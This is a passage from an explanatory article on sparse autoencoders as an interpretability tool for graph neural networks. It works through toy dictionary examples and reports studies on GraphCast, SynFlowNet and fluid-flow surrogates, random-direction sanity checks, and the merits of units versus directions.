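The first line is the encoder and the second the decoder. The matrices and the constants b and b_enc are learned by training. Each number in z belongs to one column of W_dec, a direction in the space of hidden units. The columns together form the dictionary. Training minimises

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second favours a sparse z, in which most numbers are 0, and λ sets the balance between the two. The columns keep a fixed length of 1, because otherwise training could reduce the sparsity penalty by making z small and the columns long. Some versions drop this penalty and keep only the k largest numbers in z.

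In network B, the activations at a nitro group are (1, 2). A dictionary whose columns are the axes of the two units reconstructs them with z = (1, 2) and a penalty of 3λ. A dictionary with the columns (1, 2)/√5 and (2, 1)/√5 needs only the first column, with z = (√5, 0) and a penalty of about 2.24λ. The second dictionary lowers the penalty for amines by the same amount. Training therefore favours this dictionary, which has a separate feature for each group.

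This works because the two groups occur at different nodes. If the autoencoder were trained only on pooled activations and every molecule had one group of each kind, h would always be (3, 3). The penalty would be 2√5λ ≈ 4.47λ with two features, but √18λ ≈ 4.24λ with one feature in the direction (1, 1)/√2. The autoencoder would therefore merge the nitro and amine groups into one feature.

### What autoencoders have found in graph networks

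Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on graph-based models of the weather, of molecules and of flowing fluids.

MacMillan and Ouellette collected a list of activations at each node of the weather model GraphCast for every six hours from 1979 to 2019, about 2.4 billion lists. Their main autoencoder had 4,096 features, with at most 32 active at a node. One was the cyclone feature from the third section. Others tracked atmospheric rivers (long, narrow bands of moist air), rainfall, or daytime heating in deserts. Two tracked the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, although GraphCast's inputs include no data on ice.

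MacMillan and Ouellette also tested whether the cyclone feature affects forecasts. Starting from Hurricane Ida, they multiplied the feature by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5 in each of 40 forecast steps, or ten days. They did not change anything the autoencoder could not reconstruct. Higher factors produced stronger winds and lower pressure, while the storm kept roughly the same path. Wind and pressure also stayed in physical balance, except at the highest factor, which made the storm grow without limit. The other cyclones they tried responded similarly. This is good evidence that forecasts depend on the feature, but they note that the physical balance may come from later layers correcting the disturbance.

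For comparison, they trained an autoencoder on a GraphCast with random weights. The autoencoder's features also varied by day and season, because the weather data vary that way, but most were active in fixed regions of the globe instead of following weather patterns. This comparison was qualitative. A cyclone score for the untrained network would show more precisely what training contributed.

For molecules, A S and colleagues first used an autoencoder that reduced SynFlowNet's 256 pooled activations to 128 numbers. With only 128 numbers, it cannot give each of more than 256 features its own number, so it summarises the mixture instead of separating it. One of the numbers had a correlation of 0.76 with molecular size, and others correlated more weakly with polarity. A S and colleagues say this autoencoder does not support claims about single features.

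In a 2026 revision, they added an autoencoder with 1,024 features, of which 64 were active on average. Besides the boron and halogen features from the fifth section, it had a feature for molecules without a benzene ring. None of the 30 molecules that most strongly activated this feature had a benzene ring, compared with 93% of 30 molecules that did not activate it. They also set individual features to zero and measured how well probes could still predict chemical properties from the reconstructed activations. For the features with substantial effects, predictions of one property worsened 8 to 23 times as much as predictions of the others did on average. They did not generate new molecules in this test, so it does not show that SynFlowNet itself uses these features.

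Hu and Liu (2025), in *Interpreting CFD Surrogates through Sparse Autoencoders*, examined a graph network that predicts the flow of a fluid around a cylinder. They rewrote its 128 units per node as 1,024 features. Single features were active in different regions, such as along the walls or in the wake behind the cylinder. They then picked the nodes where a set of top features had the highest total activation and compared them with the 10% of nodes where the fluid rotated most. The best F1 was 0.60, compared with 0.55 for ranking nodes by the overall size of their activations, so using many features together gave a modest advantage. One of the three ways of choosing top features also scored 0.55, no better than that ranking.

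A follow-up study gives a better reason for using combinations of units. Hu, Glatt and Liu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization*, shifted the timing of the predicted vortices by changing the network's activations. This reduced the error by 26.1% with autoencoder features, by 16.0% with principal components (perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most), and by 4.1% with the original units. Scaling a feature instead, as in the GraphCast experiment, either had no effect or made the predictions much worse.

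Almost all of these features describe physical conditions or chemical composition, not motifs. The halogen and boron features can be computed from the input atom types alone. The feature for missing benzene rings comes closest to a motif, but it could also respond to a general lack of aromatic atoms. Because SynFlowNet's autoencoder works on pooled activations, we cannot check which atoms are involved.

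GraphCast does have features that depend on graph structure. MacMillan and Ouellette call them grid-locked because they follow the fixed grid of nodes, some of which have long-range connections. This grid is the same for every forecast, so these features reflect the network's design rather than a pattern found in only some inputs. An autoencoder trained on the cycle dataset would be a more direct test, since the position of every triangle and hexagon in that dataset is known.

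### Comparison with random directions

A feature that looks meaningful is weak evidence if random directions produce similar ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested this on artificial data. They mixed 3,200 known features into vectors of 100 numbers, with about 20 present at a time, and trained four types of autoencoder with 3,200 features each.

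When some features were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder reconstructed about 71% of the variance. But three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. The features they recovered were almost all among the most common. Autoencoders may therefore miss rare motifs, since leaving one out adds little to the total reconstruction error.

On language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with versions that kept some parts random. These scored almost as well on three common tests:

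- how well a short description predicts when a feature is active: 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders
- how well single features identify known concepts: 0.69 against 0.72
- how precisely changing features edits the model's answers: 0.73 against 0.72

The closest match came from a version whose directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. This limit still leaves considerable room for learning, because up to 36% of a direction's squared length can be new. Autoencoders with fixed random directions did worse. They explained 58% of the variance and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing, compared with 85% and 0.72 to 0.74 for a fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not as proof that autoencoders learn nothing.

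Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar pattern in the lists of 64 numbers that another model computes for each point in satellite images. A typical number matched 12 of 20 groups of concepts, such as water or cropland. Of the autoencoder's features, 88% matched at most one group, though most matched none. Features with fixed random directions were just as specific, but learned directions reconstructed the lists better, leaving an eighth as much variance unexplained.

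Sparsity alone can therefore make features look specific. None of the studies on graph-based models tests whether the features of a random dictionary would match concepts just as well, which would show whether training the autoencoder matters. The comparison with an untrained GraphCast tests only whether training the network matters. The cyclone feature is the best of 4,096 candidates, so comparing it with the best feature of an equally large random dictionary would be especially useful.

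### A unit or a direction?

Directions can explain a network better than units can. In network B, the readout weights are 1/3 for both u and w. For nitrobenzene, these units contribute 1/3 and 2/3 to the score, which does not identify a nitro detector. With the dictionary above, the nitro feature has z = √5 and the direction (1, 2)/√5, so it contributes (1 + 2)/3 = 1. The amine feature contributes 0. These are the same contributions that units a and b make in network A, so the explanation by directions is the same for both networks, although their units differ.

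Directions also separate the two groups in B, which the fourth section's activation rules could not do with a threshold of 0. Among real graph networks, GraphCast's cyclone feature is the best example of a direction that works far better than any single unit.

The drawback of directions is that they depend on the method used to find them. A unit is part of the network, so two researchers who study unit 11 study the same numbers. A probe's direction depends on the concept someone chose and on the graphs used to fit it. If the training graphs that contain triangles are exactly those that contain hexagons, graph-level probes for the two motifs have the same labels and will find the same direction.

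Learning a dictionary does not require choosing a concept in advance, but the resulting features depend on the dictionary's size, sparsity and random starting weights. A S and colleagues trained their larger autoencoder five times on the same activations and matched each feature with the most similar one from another run. The average cosine similarity between matches was 0.237, only slightly above the 0.214 for random dictionaries, and only 2.7% of features had a match above 0.5. They therefore limit their claims about individual features to the small group that reappears across runs.
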